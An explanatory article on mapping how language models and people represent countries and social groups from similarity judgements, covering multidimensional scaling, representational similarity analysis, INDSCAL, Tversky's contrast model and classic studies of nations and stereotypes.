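# Mapping How Language Models Represent Countries and Social Groups Through Similarity Judgements

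## What a similarity judgement is and how many of them become a map

A similarity judgement is a graded or comparative answer about how alike two things are, such as a reply to "How alike are Brazil and India, from 1 to 9?" Unlike a factual question such as "What is the capital of Brazil?", this question has no single correct answer. Psychologists have collected similarity judgements since at least the 1950s, at first for colours and sounds and later for concepts, numbers and nations. Researchers now ask language models for them too.

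The rating question leaves the basis of comparison open, so it can reveal how a model weighs different features of countries, which the factual question cannot. Brazil and India are both large federal democracies with middling incomes, but they differ in language, religion and the empire that once ruled them. Any rating of the pair gives each of these features some weight, even if the rater couldn't say how much. Two models could get every capital city right and still weigh the features differently. One rating of 5 shows very little about the weights, but a few hundred ratings over many pairs show a good deal. For example, language and religion probably count for a lot if Brazil is rated close to Portugal and far from India, whereas size and income probably do if it is rated close to India and Indonesia.

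### What a language model computes and what it outputs

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. It learns to do this by training on a very large body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The text a user supplies is called the prompt. To produce an answer, the model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

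Temperature is the setting that governs the picking. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, which makes the answer to a given prompt nearly repeatable. At higher temperatures it draws at random, and improbable tokens get more of a chance as the temperature rises. A rating therefore belongs to a model together with a prompt and a temperature, and careful studies vary or at least report both. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which places models on a map of national values, is a fair picture of current practice: temperature 0 for models whose files anyone can download, each company's default setting for the others, and ten versions of the standing instructions that precede the questions. (The positions on that map come from answers to ten survey questions, so it is not a map of similarity judgements.)

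A language model turns a prompt into probabilities for the next token through a series of layers. Each layer takes a long list of numbers for every token in the text and turns it into a new list, and the model computes the probabilities from the last layer's output. These numbers are called activations, or hidden states. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers, and Gemma-3-12B from Google has 48. Anyone who has a model's files can record its activations, but outsiders cannot do this if a company offers the model only as an online service.

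People use the phrase "how the model represents countries" for at least three different things:

- A direct assertion is what the model states when someone asks the question outright, for example whether Brazil resembles India more than Portugal.
- A judged map is the arrangement of items that a researcher recovers from many similarity judgements. The model outputs only the separate ratings and never the arrangement.
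- An internal arrangement comes from the activations, and nobody has to ask the model about similarity to get it.

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, built an internal arrangement of 75 countries in this way. They gave three models thousands of everyday situations, such as a guest handing over a wrapped present, with the country named in the prompt. They recorded the activations of one middle layer where the answer begins and averaged them across each country's situations. The distance between two countries is the cosine distance between their averages, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, treated as directions. It is zero when the two lists point the same way.

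The three measurements may not agree. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from work on gender. When asked to attach either "Julia" or "Ben" to a series of words, GPT-4 often put Julia with home, parent and wedding, and Ben with office, management and salary. When asked directly whether women are poor at management, it gave a cautious answer and advised against stereotyping. Ku and colleagues suspect that the further training companies use to make chat models' answers safe and acceptable changes what the models assert but leaves the associations in place. They may well be right, but the two prompts test different things. A model can pair a name with a word simply because the two often occur together in text, whereas answering the direct question means endorsing or rejecting a claim about ability. The case does show that a direct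 assertion is a poor substitute for the other measurements.

### From ratings to a similarity matrix

A similarity matrix is a table with one row and one column for each item, and each cell holds the similarity of the row's item to the column's item. The diagonal compares each item with itself, so it carries no information. If the order within a pair does not matter, each pair needs only one cell, and n items give n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Four countries give 6 pairs, the 75 countries used by Arif and colleagues give 2,775, and the 193 members of the United Nations would give 18,528.

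This growth has always limited studies with people. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models*, estimate that even a hundred or so items require about ten thousand judgements. They count every cell of the table; one judgement per pair would take a little under five thousand. A model can make that many judgements in one run. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, had several models that accept images as well as text rate all 64,620 pairs among 360 photographs of rocks. In the human data for the same photographs, most pairs had only one or two ratings.

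The procedure Sanders and colleagues used to collect similarity judgements of rocks can be applied to countries almost unchanged. Their prompt told the model that it was assisting in a study, explained a scale on which 1 meant most dissimilar, 5 moderately similar and 9 most similar, and asked for a single number with no reasoning. For GPT-4o, they retrieved the twenty most likely responses with their log-probabilities and used these to compute a weighted average of the ratings. This preserves differences that the single most likely answer would hide. If a model gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.4, the weighted average is 4.4, while the most likely answer is 4, the same as for a pair the model almost always rates 4.

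A rating is also a predicted token, so it is subject to the biases of token prediction. Ku and colleagues found that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in written text. GPT-4o's ratings of the rocks showed a comparable bias, bunching towards the low end compared with people's. When Sanders and colleagues wrote a second prompt that encouraged the model to use the middle of the scale, the ratings spread out. The two sets still correlated at 0.92, so the prompt had mostly stretched the scale without reordering the pairs.

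A researcher can also fill the table without ratings, by counting which words a model picks or produces in response to each cue and treating two cues as similar when their counts are alike. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) does this with forced-choice and free-association tasks.

The order of the items in a pair can also affect the judgement. *The Past, Present, and Future of Multidimensional Scaling* (Groenen and Borg, 2013) describes a classic 1957 experiment in which 598 people who did not know Morse code heard pairs of signals and judged them "same" or "different". For the signals of B and D, the rate of "same" answers was 31% in one order and 62% in the other. Distances on a map cannot reproduce this difference, because the distance from B to D is the same as the distance from D to B. Researchers usually average the two rates and treat the difference as error. It may not be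 error, however. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human similarity judgements systematically break the rules of distance.

### From the matrix to a map

A table of 2,775 numbers is hard to read. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns it into a picture in which each country is a point and similar countries are close together. It places the points so that the distances between them match the judged dissimilarities as closely as possible.

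The procedure starts by turning similarities into dissimilarities, for instance by subtracting each rating from 9, so that the most similar pairs get 0. The researcher chooses a number of dimensions, often two, and the program gives every item a provisional position. It then computes all the distances between the points. In two dimensions the distance between items i and j is the familiar one from school geometry:

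d_ij = √[(x_i − x_j)² + (y_i − y_j)²]

Next the program measures how badly these distances match the data, shifts the points a little so as to reduce the mismatch, and repeats until no small shift helps. The standard measure of mismatch is stress, which the mathematician Joseph Kruskal introduced:

Stress = √[ Σ (d̂_ij − d_ij)² / Σ d_ij² ]

Both sums run over all pairs. The program derives the target distance d̂_ij from the pair's judged dissimilarity. Dividing by the squared distances stops the program from making the errors small by shrinking the map to a single point.

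Suppose that three countries A, B and C have judged dissimilarities of 3 (A and B), 4 (A and C) and 5 (B and C), and that these numbers are the target distances. Points in a plane can match all three exactly. If A is at (0, 0), B at (3, 0) and C at (0, 4), the distance from B to C is 5, because 3² + 4² = 5², so the stress is zero.

On a line they cannot fit. With A in the middle, the distance from B to C has to equal the other two added together, which is 7, and the data ask for 5. The best least-squares compromise spreads the surplus of 2 evenly over the three distances. A and B end up 7/3 apart, A and C 10/3, and B and C 17/3. Each distance is wrong by 2/3, so the squared error is 3 × (2/3)² = 4/3. The squared distances add up to 146/3, and the stress is √(4/146), or about 0.17. (Groenen and Borg print the formula without the square root, which would give 0.027 for the same map, so it pays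 to check which version a study uses.)

The line also shows how a program can go wrong. If it starts with B in the middle, the surplus is 3 + 5 − 4 = 4, and the lowest squared error it can reach is 16/3, four times that of the better arrangement. To get to the better arrangement, it would have to move A past B, which raises the error along the way. A program that accepts only improvements therefore stays where it is, at what mathematicians call a local minimum. Groenen and Borg report that local minima are frequent in maps with few dimensions. The remedy is to run the program from several different starting arrangements and keep the best result, or to start from a good guess. Marjieh and colleagues used both approaches.

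So far the targets have been the dissimilarities themselves, which treats the steps on the rating scale as equal. Nobody knows whether the step from 2 to 3 means as much as the step from 7 to 8. *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis* (Kruskal, 1964) requires only that distances rise when dissimilarities rise. The program chooses the targets that fit best while keeping that order. This method, called nonmetric or ordinal MDS, suits language models because it ignores differences in how the scale is used, as long as the order of the pairs stays the same. The two prompts that Sanders and colleagues tried on GPT-4o gave different spreads of ratings but nearly identical maps.

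On the line with A in the middle, the three distances are in the same order as the three dissimilarities, so ordinal MDS would report a stress of zero even though the map gets every number wrong. Three items are too few to test anything, and six are hardly better. In *Data Fit (Stress) vs. Model Fit (Recovery) in Multidimensional Scaling*, Borg (2020) applied ordinal MDS to random numbers and found that six points in a plane had an average stress of 0.06, which is excellent by a common rule of thumb that sets the threshold at 0.10. With fifty points, the average was 0.37.

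Fixed cut-offs for stress therefore reject some good maps and accept some bad ones. Borg also simulated maps whose true shape he knew, adding errors about as large as the spread of the distances. With twenty points, the average stress was 0.18, which is too high by the standards of many textbooks, yet the recovered positions correlated with the true ones at 0.92. Adding more points raised the stress but generally improved the recovery, because each point's position has to fit its distances to many other points, so the errors partly cancel. It makes more sense to compare a map's stress with the stress of random data of the same size. Borg also repeats an older rule that the number of items should be more than four times the number of dimensions, and advises against two-dimensional maps of fewer than ten items.

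The number of dimensions is partly a matter of judgement. Adding a dimension can never make the best fit worse, so choosing the map with the lowest stress would always favour the most complicated one. Researchers instead look for the point after which extra dimensions barely improve the fit, and they ask whether they can interpret the resulting map. Sanders and colleagues computed maps with 2 to 12 dimensions and concentrated on 8, because an earlier study of people had settled on 8 for the same rocks. In GPT-4o's eight-dimensional map, the rocks' positions on the red–green axis correlated with the human ones at only 0.32. When the team allowed ten dimensions and then rotated the result onto the human map, the correlation rose to 0.80. The ratings had contained the colour information all along, but eight dimensions were too few to capture it.

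The axes of a map made from similarity judgements have no meaning of their own, though readers tend to take them too seriously. Turning the triangle of A, B and C by any angle, or flipping it over, leaves every distance the same, so the ratings don't determine which way is up. Interpreting directions on the map requires information from outside the ratings. For a map of countries, a researcher could take income per head and look for the direction in which it rises most steadily. On the Morse map, signal length varied along a diagonal from one corner to the other, and the share of dashes increased towards the top, although the program had been given neither property. Sanders and colleagues used people's ratings of seven attributes of the rocks, such as lightness, grain size and shininess, and rotated and stretched each model's map to match them.

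Clusters and regions of a map can be informative as well as directions. Groenen and Borg contrast Kruskal, who began by asking what a map's dimensions meant, with the sociologist Louis Guttman, who treated the axes as mere scaffolding and counted any cluster or region that matched prior knowledge of the items as a finding. Guttman's reading is often more natural for countries, since a bloc or a former empire is a region and need not lie along any scale. With either reading, someone who tries enough outside variables or hand-drawn boundaries will find one that fits by luck, so it is better to name them before looking at the map.

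### Comparing two arrangements without shared axes

Researchers who want to know whether a model's judged map matches its activations, or people's judgements, have to compare two arrangements that may share only the items. A judged map might have two dimensions while a layer of activations has several thousand, and there is no way to tell which activation dimensions should correspond to which map dimensions.

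Neuroscientists met this problem when they wanted to compare brains with computer models. Their solution is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the similarity matrices and leaves the coordinates alone. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, set it out in three steps. Record the pattern of activity that each item evokes. Compute the dissimilarity of every pair of patterns and enter it in a matrix. Then correlate that matrix with another one over the same items:

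RSA score = correlation(a, b)

Here a and b are lists of the entries above the diagonal of the two matrices, with the pairs in the same order. The correlation can be Pearson's, which measures how closely the values follow a straight line, or Spearman's, which uses only the ranks and is safer when comparing ratings with a very different kind of distance. Without ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6ΣD²/[m(m² − 1)], where m is the number of pairs and D is the difference between a pair's two ranks.

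An example with four countries and invented numbers:

| Pair | Judged dissimilarity | Rank | Activation distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil–Portugal | 2 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| India–Japan | 3 | 2 | 0.16 | 3 |
| Brazil–India | 4 | 3 | 0.14 | 2 |
| Portugal–India | 5 | 4 | 0.22 | 5 |
| Portugal–Japan | 6 | 5 | 0.19 | 4 |
| Brazil–Japan | 7 | 6 | 0.30 | 6 |

Four pairs are each off by one rank, so ΣD² is 4, and the score is 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89. The comparison requires only one number per pair of countries in each column, so it can be made without knowing what any single activation stands for.

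A score of 0.89 from four countries is weaker evidence than it looks. The six pairs are not independent, because each country appears in three of them and one oddly placed country affects all three. The usual test shuffles the country labels on one of the matrices many times and counts how often the shuffled version scores at least as high as the real one. Four labels have only 24 orderings, so even a perfect match would have at least a 1 in 24 chance of arising from shuffling alone.

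A high correlation between two sets of distances can also hide a difference in shape. In Borg's example, three points with distances 1, 2 and 3 lie on a straight line and three points with distances 2, 3 and 4 form a triangle, yet the two sets of distances correlate perfectly. He prefers a coefficient that does not subtract the averages first. It is 0.993 here, which is below 1 and so reflects the difference, but it averages 0.83 even for two random arrangements of ten points. A low correlation can mislead as well. Sanders and colleagues point out that people and models may use the same features but weight them differently, so that the matrices agree poorly even though the separate dimensions match well. They therefore rotated the maps onto each other in addition to correlating the matrices.

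People's judgements can differ from the patterns in their brain activity, so a mismatch between a language model's ratings and one of its layers would not be unique to machines. In one study that Kriegeskorte and Kievit review, both people's explicit judgements and activity in a visual region of the brain separated living from lifeless things and faces from bodies. The judgements also separated human from non-human and man-made from natural, but those divisions were much weaker in the brain activity.

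### The case for using similarity judgements on language models

Ku and colleagues argue that understanding language models poses an old problem for psychology, which spent most of its history inferring how minds work from behaviour alone. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between three levels: the problem a system solves, the representations and procedures it uses, and the physical parts that carry them out. Similarity judgements belong to the middle level. They help researchers find out how a system organises a domain when its internals are inaccessible or consist of billions of unlabelled numbers.

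The companies behind many leading models do not release the model files, so outsiders can study only the models' behaviour. A rating prompt works on any model that answers questions. Ku and colleagues also think the question's vagueness is useful. Similarity is "ambiguous by design", and because the prompt does not name the features to compare, the pattern of answers has to reflect how the system itself divides up the domain. The same prompt works on people, so their answers can be compared directly with a model's.

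Their best evidence comes from the senses. GPT-3 rated pairs of musical tones as less alike the further apart they were, but as more alike again when they were an octave apart. MDS turned these ratings into a helix, the shape psychologists know from human listeners. GPT-4's ratings of colours produced a colour wheel. These results are impressive because GPT-3 learned only from text and GPT-4 was given no images in this experiment. But the human answers were already known and described in textbooks, so a model could in principle have learned the colour wheel, for example, from a description. No textbook gives the correct arrangement of countries, so a successful map of them is harder to recognise but also harder to dismiss as a copy of a published description.

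Ku and colleagues claim only that similarity judgements put strong constraints on the underlying representation. Different internal arrangements could still produce the same ratings. They also warn that finding a pattern in a model's activations does not establish that the model uses it. Testing that requires an intervention, in which a researcher deliberately changes the activations and sees whether the output changes.

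## What people's judgements of nations and social groups showed

Psychologists were making maps of countries from similarity judgements by the end of the 1960s. In 1968 Myron Wish of Bell Laboratories asked 18 students in his psychological measurement class to rate every pair of twelve nations from 1 ("very different") to 9 ("very similar"), according to the University of Essex's notes on the data. He published the study in 1971 as *Individual Differences in Perceptions and Preferences Among Nations*. The students were not told which characteristics to compare. *Wish dataset*, an R Project help page for the statistical language R, describes the characteristics as "information to discover rather than to impose".

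Twelve nations give 66 pairs. Voteview, a political science site with teaching material on scaling, prints the average rating of each. These are the averages for six of the nations:

| | USSR | Japan | China | Cuba | Congo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 5.00 | 6.06 | 2.56 | 3.17 | 2.39 |
| USSR | | 4.61 | 5.72 | 5.44 | 3.39 |
| Japan | | | 4.17 | 2.94 | 3.39 |
| China | | | | 5.50 | 4.00 |
| Cuba | | | | | 4.56 |

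The highest average similarity rating was 6.67, for the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. Two pairs tied for the lowest, at 2.39: the United States and Congo, and Brazil and China. Geographic distance seems to have mattered little, since Cuba lies about 150 kilometres from Florida but the students rated it much more similar to China than to the United States. They also rated some enemies as more similar than the average pair, which scored 4.3. The United States and the Soviet Union scored 5.00 in the middle of the Cold War, and Egypt and Israel scored 4.67 a year after the Six-Day War.

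TIBCO's *Multidimensional Scaling*, a manual for a statistics program, applies the method to these ratings and uses two dimensions, because stress falls little after the second. It also gives the usual reading of the map, from a 1978 textbook by Kruskal and Wish. They rotated the map by about 45 degrees and read one axis as developed against underdeveloped and the other as pro-Western against pro-communist. The table fits this reading fairly well. The United States and China differed on both axes, and their similarity rating was 2.56. The Soviet Union resembled the United States in development and China in politics, and its similarity rating with each was middling or high.

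The two axes don't fully explain the students' ratings. Brazil and India were both poor and outside the communist bloc, so by those axes they should have been rated more similar than Brazil and Cuba. But the students rated Brazil and Cuba more similar, at 5.28 compared with 4.50 for Brazil and India. This was probably because of region or a shared Iberian and Catholic past, neither of which is an axis on this map.

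### Naming the axes and allowing people to differ

Kruskal and Wish's labels are plausible, but a reader familiar with the Cold War could have supplied them without any data. A better way to name an axis is to collect separate ratings of each nation on stated attributes. In *Differences in Perceived Similarity of Nations*, Wish, Deutsch and Biener (1972) had 90 students from 15 countries rate 21 nations on 18 attributes.

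Regression connects such ratings to a map. Suppose that nation j sits at (x_j, y_j) and has an average score for, say, industrial development. The researcher finds the numbers c, b₁ and b₂ that come closest to satisfying

score_j = c + b₁x_j + b₂y_j

for all the nations together. The score then rises fastest in the direction (b₁, b₂). If b₁ and b₂ are equal, this direction runs at 45 degrees to the printed axes, which is how a researcher would discover that a map needs turning by that amount. The multiple correlation, R, measures how well the positions predict the scores.

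R, like stress, should be compared with the value expected by chance. On a two-dimensional map of n nations, an attribute made of random numbers has an average R² of 2/(n − 1). That is 0.10 for 21 nations but 0.18 for the twelve on Wish's first map, where an R of about 0.4 would therefore be no better than chance. Even when R is high, the attribute is only a rough label for a direction on the map. Wealth, literacy and life expectancy rise together across countries, so all three would point roughly the same way, and the regression cannot show which of them the raters had in mind.

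Wish's map has another limitation, which is that it comes from averages. Someone preoccupied with ideology and someone preoccupied with living standards may have no quarrel about the facts and still rate the same pairs very differently. In a 2016 commentary for the Psychometric Society, Willem Heiser explains that researchers usually treated such differences as random variation until J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang published a method in 1970 that became known as INDSCAL. It assumes that everyone uses the same dimensions but that each person gives each dimension a weight of their own. For person i, the distance between items j and k is

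d_ijk = √[ Σ_t w_it (x_jt − x_kt)² ]

where x_jt is the position of item j on dimension t and w_it is the weight that person i gives to that dimension. A weight of zero means that the person ignores it. Nations were one of the two examples with which Carroll and Chang illustrated the method, using data that Wish had collected.

A made-up example shows how the weights affect distance. Suppose the Soviet Union is 4 units from the United States on politics and 1 on development, and 1 unit from China on politics and 4 on development. For a rater who gives politics a weight of 1 and development a weight of 0.25, the Soviet Union is √(16 + 0.25), or 4.03, from the United States and √(1 + 4), or 2.24, from China. For a rater with the weights reversed, it is 2.24 from the United States and 4.03 from China. If a researcher averages the two raters' distances, the Soviet Union comes out equally far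 from both countries, which matches neither rater's judgement.

The weights also help determine the orientation of the axes. Rotating a map doesn't change its distances, but stretching it along its political axis changes them differently from stretching it along a diagonal. As a result, usually only one orientation lets a single set of weights per person reproduce everybody's ratings. Carroll and Chang regarded this as one of the method's main strengths, because researchers don't have to rotate the map by eye.

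### Tversky's contrast model

All of this assumes that dissimilarity behaves like distance, which Tversky (1977) disputed in *Features of Similarity*. Distances obey three rules: everything is at distance zero from itself, the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a, and a direct route is never longer than a detour. Tversky considered the first rule problematic for similarity, the second false and the third unconvincing.

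Tversky's example against the third rule, adapted from William James, uses countries. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, yet Jamaica and Russia had little in common. If similarity were nearness, Jamaica and Russia could not be so far apart. Tversky admitted, however, that ratings can hardly refute the rule. To turn Wish's average similarity ratings into dissimilarities, one must subtract them from some number, and the ratings do not determine which. If one subtracts from 9, the dissimilarity of the United States and China is 6.44 and the detour through the Soviet Union is 4.00 + 3.28 = 7.28, so the rule holds, as it does for all 220 triangles among the twelve nations. If one subtracts from 7, the direct route is 4.44 and the detour is 3.28, so the rule fails.

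Tversky thought that a few quantitative dimensions suit colours and tones, whereas faces, countries and personalities are better described by many qualitative features. In his contrast model each object is a set of features, and similarity depends on which features match:

s(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

A and B are the feature sets of a and b. A∩B contains the features they share, A−B those that only a has, and B−A those that only b has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights that depend on the task. Shared features raise similarity and distinctive features lower it.

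Tversky derived this formula from assumptions about the order of people's judgements. One is that adding a shared feature or removing a distinctive one always increases similarity. Another is that if two comparisons have one component in common (b's distinctive features, for instance), only the other two components determine which comparison yields more similarity. He proved that, given these and three more technical assumptions, some function f and set of weights reproduce the order of the judgements.

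The asymmetry comes from a further assumption, which he called the focusing hypothesis. The question "How similar is North Korea to China?" has a subject, North Korea, and a referent, China. People attend mainly to the subject, so its distinctive features count for more and α is larger than β. Suppose that the two countries' common features measure 10, China's distinctive features 8 and North Korea's 3, with θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. Then

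- North Korea to China: 10 − 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 8 = 6
- China to North Korea: 10 − 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 3 = 3

China has more unshared features than North Korea, and they weigh heavily only when China is the subject. In the question "How similar are China and North Korea to each other?", neither country alone is the subject, so α and β should be equal. With both at 0.5, the score is 4.5 in either order.

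The model needs numbers for features, but nobody can list everything people know about China, and anyone who chose the features after seeing the ratings could explain any rating. Tversky's best answer to this problem was a study of vehicles. Forty students listed the characteristic features of twelve vehicles, and 48 others rated the similarity of all 66 pairs. The ratings correlated at 0.68 with the number of shared features and at −0.36 with the number of distinctive ones. Taking account of how many students had listed each feature strengthened the correlations to 0.84 and −0.64, and the two measures together correlated at 0.87 with the ratings. The features came from people who had not been asked about similarity, so the agreement is good evidence for the model, though countries would be a harder test than vehicles.

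### Twenty-one pairs of countries

Tversky predicted that people would judge a less prominent country to be more similar to a more prominent one than the other way round, and he could test this without listing the countries' features. *Studies of Similarity*, by Tversky and Gati, gives the fullest account. The participants were social science undergraduates at two Israeli universities. Tversky and Gati chose 21 pairs in which one country seemed clearly more prominent, such as the United States and Mexico, or Belgium and Luxembourg. To check this, they asked 68 students to name the more prominent country in each pair, and more than two thirds agreed with them on every pair but one.

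Another 69 students then chose between two phrases for each pair of countries, "a is similar to b" and "b is similar to a". For every pair, most chose the phrase that put the more prominent country second, as the referent. For China and North Korea, 66 of the 69 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China". The smallest majority, 65.7%, was for the United States and the Soviet Union, where one would expect the least agreement about which country was more prominent.

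Two further groups of 77 students rated the same 21 pairs of countries on a scale from 1 to 20. One group rated how similar the first country was to the second, and the other rated how similar the second was to the first. Tversky and Gati balanced the lists so that the prominent country came first in about half the pairs. On average, students gave ratings 0.42 points higher when comparing the less prominent country to the prominent one than when comparing in the other direction. This difference was statistically significant across both pairs and students (p < 0.01 for both). Two groups of 23 students rated difference instead, and their ratings were 0.63 points higher when they judged how different the prominent country was from the less prominent one than when they judged the reverse.

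Individual pairs varied:

| Prominent country (p) and other country (q) | Chose "q is similar to p" | Similarity of p to q | Similarity of q to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, North Korea | 95.6% | 13.13 | over 14 |
| USSR, Syria | 98.5% | 6.61 | over 8 |
| USA, Mexico | 91.1% | 6.46 | over 7.5 |
| Japan, Philippines | 94.2% | 12.37 | under 12 |
| West Germany, Austria | 87.0% | 15.60 | under 15.5 |

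The last two pairs went against the prediction even though the students had strongly preferred the predicted phrase. So the choice of phrase is a much more sensitive test than the ratings, but it may partly measure a habit of speech about which of the two to name last.

The effect on ratings is also small. With the prominent country as the subject, average ratings ran from 3.41 for the Soviet Union and Israel to 16.96 for the United States and Canada, so an asymmetry of 0.42 is about 3% of the range. Tversky and Gati conceded that symmetry may be a good first approximation and that a Euclidean map may still describe such data usefully. Researchers have since given language models the same country pairs, and the models' asymmetries can be compared with the human figure of 0.42 points out of 20.

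Tversky also found asymmetry in data from the earlier Morse code experiment, which had not been designed to test for it. If the differences between the two orders were only error, they would favour neither direction. But in 555 comparisons between signals of unequal length, "same" answers were more common with the shorter signal first in 336 cases and with the longer signal first in 181, with 38 ties.

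### More similar and more different at once

Across the 21 pairs, judgements of similarity and difference had an almost perfect negative correlation (−0.98). The contrast model allows exceptions. If people attend more to shared features when judging similarity and more to distinctive features when judging difference, a pair with many of both could be judged both more similar and more different than a pair with few of either.

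For example, suppose one pair's common features have a total weight of 10 and its distinctive features a total weight of 8, while both totals are 4 for a second pair. If similarity is the common total minus the distinctive total, the first pair scores 2 and the second 0, so the first is more similar. If difference is the distinctive total minus half the common total, the first pair scores 8 − 5 = 3 and the second 4 − 2 = 2, so the first is also more different.

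Tversky and Gati tested this with separate materials, consisting of 20 sets of four countries. Each set had a well-known pair and a less familiar pair, and 50 students confirmed which pair was better known. Thirty other students then chose the more similar pair in each set, and another thirty chose the more different pair. On average, 59.1% chose the well-known pair as more similar and 54.4% chose it as more different. These percentages add up to 113.5, but they would add up to 100 if the two questions were opposites. In the best-known case, 66.7% of one group found West and East Germany more similar than Ceylon and Nepal, while 70.0% of the other group found them more different.

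A majority chose the well-known pair on both questions in six of the 20 sets, and in five sets the percentages added up to less than 100, so the Germanys are a striking example rather than a typical one. The design also does not rule out the possibility that some students simply picked the pair they knew better, whichever question they were answering. That would push the total above 100 without any shift of attention between features.

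### What "salience" refers to

Tversky used "salience" for two things. A feature is salient if it contributes a lot to a judgement, as communism did when people compared countries in 1968. An object is salient if its features add up to a lot, as the United States' presumably do. In his notation, the salience of an object is f(A), the measure of its whole feature set. China's would be 18 in the example above (10 common and 8 distinctive) and North Korea's 13. He listed intensity, frequency, familiarity, good form and informational content as things that make an object salient. Tversky and Gati's prominence vote measures the salience of countries, not of their features. Writers on INDSCAL also use "salience" for the weight a person gives to a dimension, which is closer to the salience of a feature.

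In Tversky's account, the salience of a feature has two parts. One is intensity, such as the brightness of a light or the frequency of an item, and it stays fairly stable. The other is diagnosticity, which is how useful the feature is for sorting the items on a list, so it changes with the list. Being European does not help to sort a list of European countries, but it does if the list also includes American countries.

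Tversky and Gati tested 16 pairs of neighbouring countries, half from Europe and half from the Americas. On average, people rated the same pairs 0.57 points more similar in lists that mixed the two continents than in lists from a single continent. Ratings rose for 11 of the 16 pairs, but the rating for Sweden and Norway fell by two points.

Changing a single item can have a larger effect. Tversky describes an experiment in which students chose the country most similar to Austria from three options. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. The third country changes how the others are grouped, since Norway makes Sweden look Scandinavian and Poland makes Hungary look like part of the Soviet bloc. Some of Sweden's drop might come from students choosing Norway instead, as the two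 are close substitutes, but that would not explain Hungary's 24-point gain. Austria was one of the clearer cases among 20 such sets, and the average shift was 9 percentage points. A similarity matrix therefore depends on which items the rater could see or had in mind, so two studies with different lists of countries may disagree about a pair that appears in both.

### Whether asymmetry rules out a map

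Tversky took the asymmetry of similarity ratings as a reason to model similarity with features rather than distances. The usual reply is that a map can also produce asymmetric ratings if each item has its own bias, and Robert Nosofsky argued along these lines in *Stimulus Bias, Asymmetric Similarity, and Classification* (1991). Some items may be easier to perceive or remember, which raises their ratings in one role in the comparison, whatever the other item is.

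The reply is stronger than it may seem, because the contrast model has the same form. Suppose that the measure of a set is the sum of the measures of its parts, which Tversky himself assumed in places. Then f(A−B) is f(A) − f(A∩B), and the formula becomes

s(a,b) = (θ + α + β) f(A∩B) − αf(A) − βf(B)

The first term is the same in both orders, and each of the other two depends on only one object. For North Korea and China, the first term is 2 × 10 = 20. Taking North Korea as the subject gives 20 − 0.8 × 13 − 0.2 × 18 = 6, and taking China gives 20 − 0.8 × 18 − 0.2 × 13 = 3, as before. A map-based model can replace the first term with one that falls as distance grows, and keeping the other two terms as biases gives the same asymmetry.

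So the 21 pairs are good evidence that a plain distance is not enough, but they can't decide between features and a map with biases. Both accounts could still fail. Subtracting one order from the other leaves

s(a,b) − s(b,a) = (α − β)[f(B) − f(A)]

and this difference has to add up along a chain. If the asymmetry is 1 point between Luxembourg and Belgium and 2 points between Belgium and France, it must be 3 points between Luxembourg and France. A set of ratings that broke this pattern by more than their error would show asymmetries that belong to particular pairs, and no single prominence score per country could explain them.

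Confusions between letters are often asymmetric, and critics could attribute this to people favouring certain answers. To exclude this explanation, Tversky and Yoav Cohen had 32 people say only whether two briefly flashed letters were the same, without naming them. People wrongly answered "same" in 17.1% of trials when the standard letter contained the other one, as E contains F, and in 12.4% when the other letter contained the standard. This rules out a bias towards certain responses, but not a bias attached to the letters themselves, which is what Nosofsky had in mind.

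Asymmetry also appears when people produce words instead of rating pairs. People say "tiger" in response to "leopard" more often than the reverse. Tversky accepted that "tiger" may be the more available word, but he suggested that people may also be answering an implicit question, "What is a leopard like?", in which the leopard is the subject. Anyone who builds a similarity matrix from free associations has the same difficulty telling similarity from availability.

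For most purposes a researcher can average the judgements from the two orders, make a map from the averages and keep the differences as a separate measure of prominence. Psychologists were slow to do this. Carroll and Arabie (1980) observed in *Multidimensional Scaling* that most data for such maps were still symmetric, partly because models for asymmetric data had been lacking.

### Social groups

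Similarity judgements started a debate over which dimensions people use to judge social groups. The dominant theory was the stereotype content model, which Fiske, Cuddy, Glick and Xu (2002) set out in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*. According to this model, people want to know whether a group means well (warmth) and whether it can act on its intentions (competence). Many groups are seen as high on one dimension and low on the other. Americans, for example, tend to see the elderly as warm but incompetent and the rich as competent but cold. The model also predicts that high status makes a group seem competent and that competing with one's own group makes it seem cold. Its evidence comes mainly from people rating groups on scales for warmth and competence, a task researchers have since given to language models.

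Koch, Imhoff, Dotsch and colleagues (2016), in *The ABC of Stereotypes About Groups*, objected that people who are given scales for warmth and competence can only answer in those terms. They used Wish's method in seven studies with 4,451 participants. They asked how similar groups were without naming a basis for comparison, used scaling to recover the dimensions, and used separate ratings to identify them. The first dimension was agency, or socioeconomic success, which separates the rich from the homeless. The second was beliefs, from conservative to progressive. Warmth, which they call communion, did not appear as a dimension. They named their theory the agency-beliefs-communion (ABC) model after all three.

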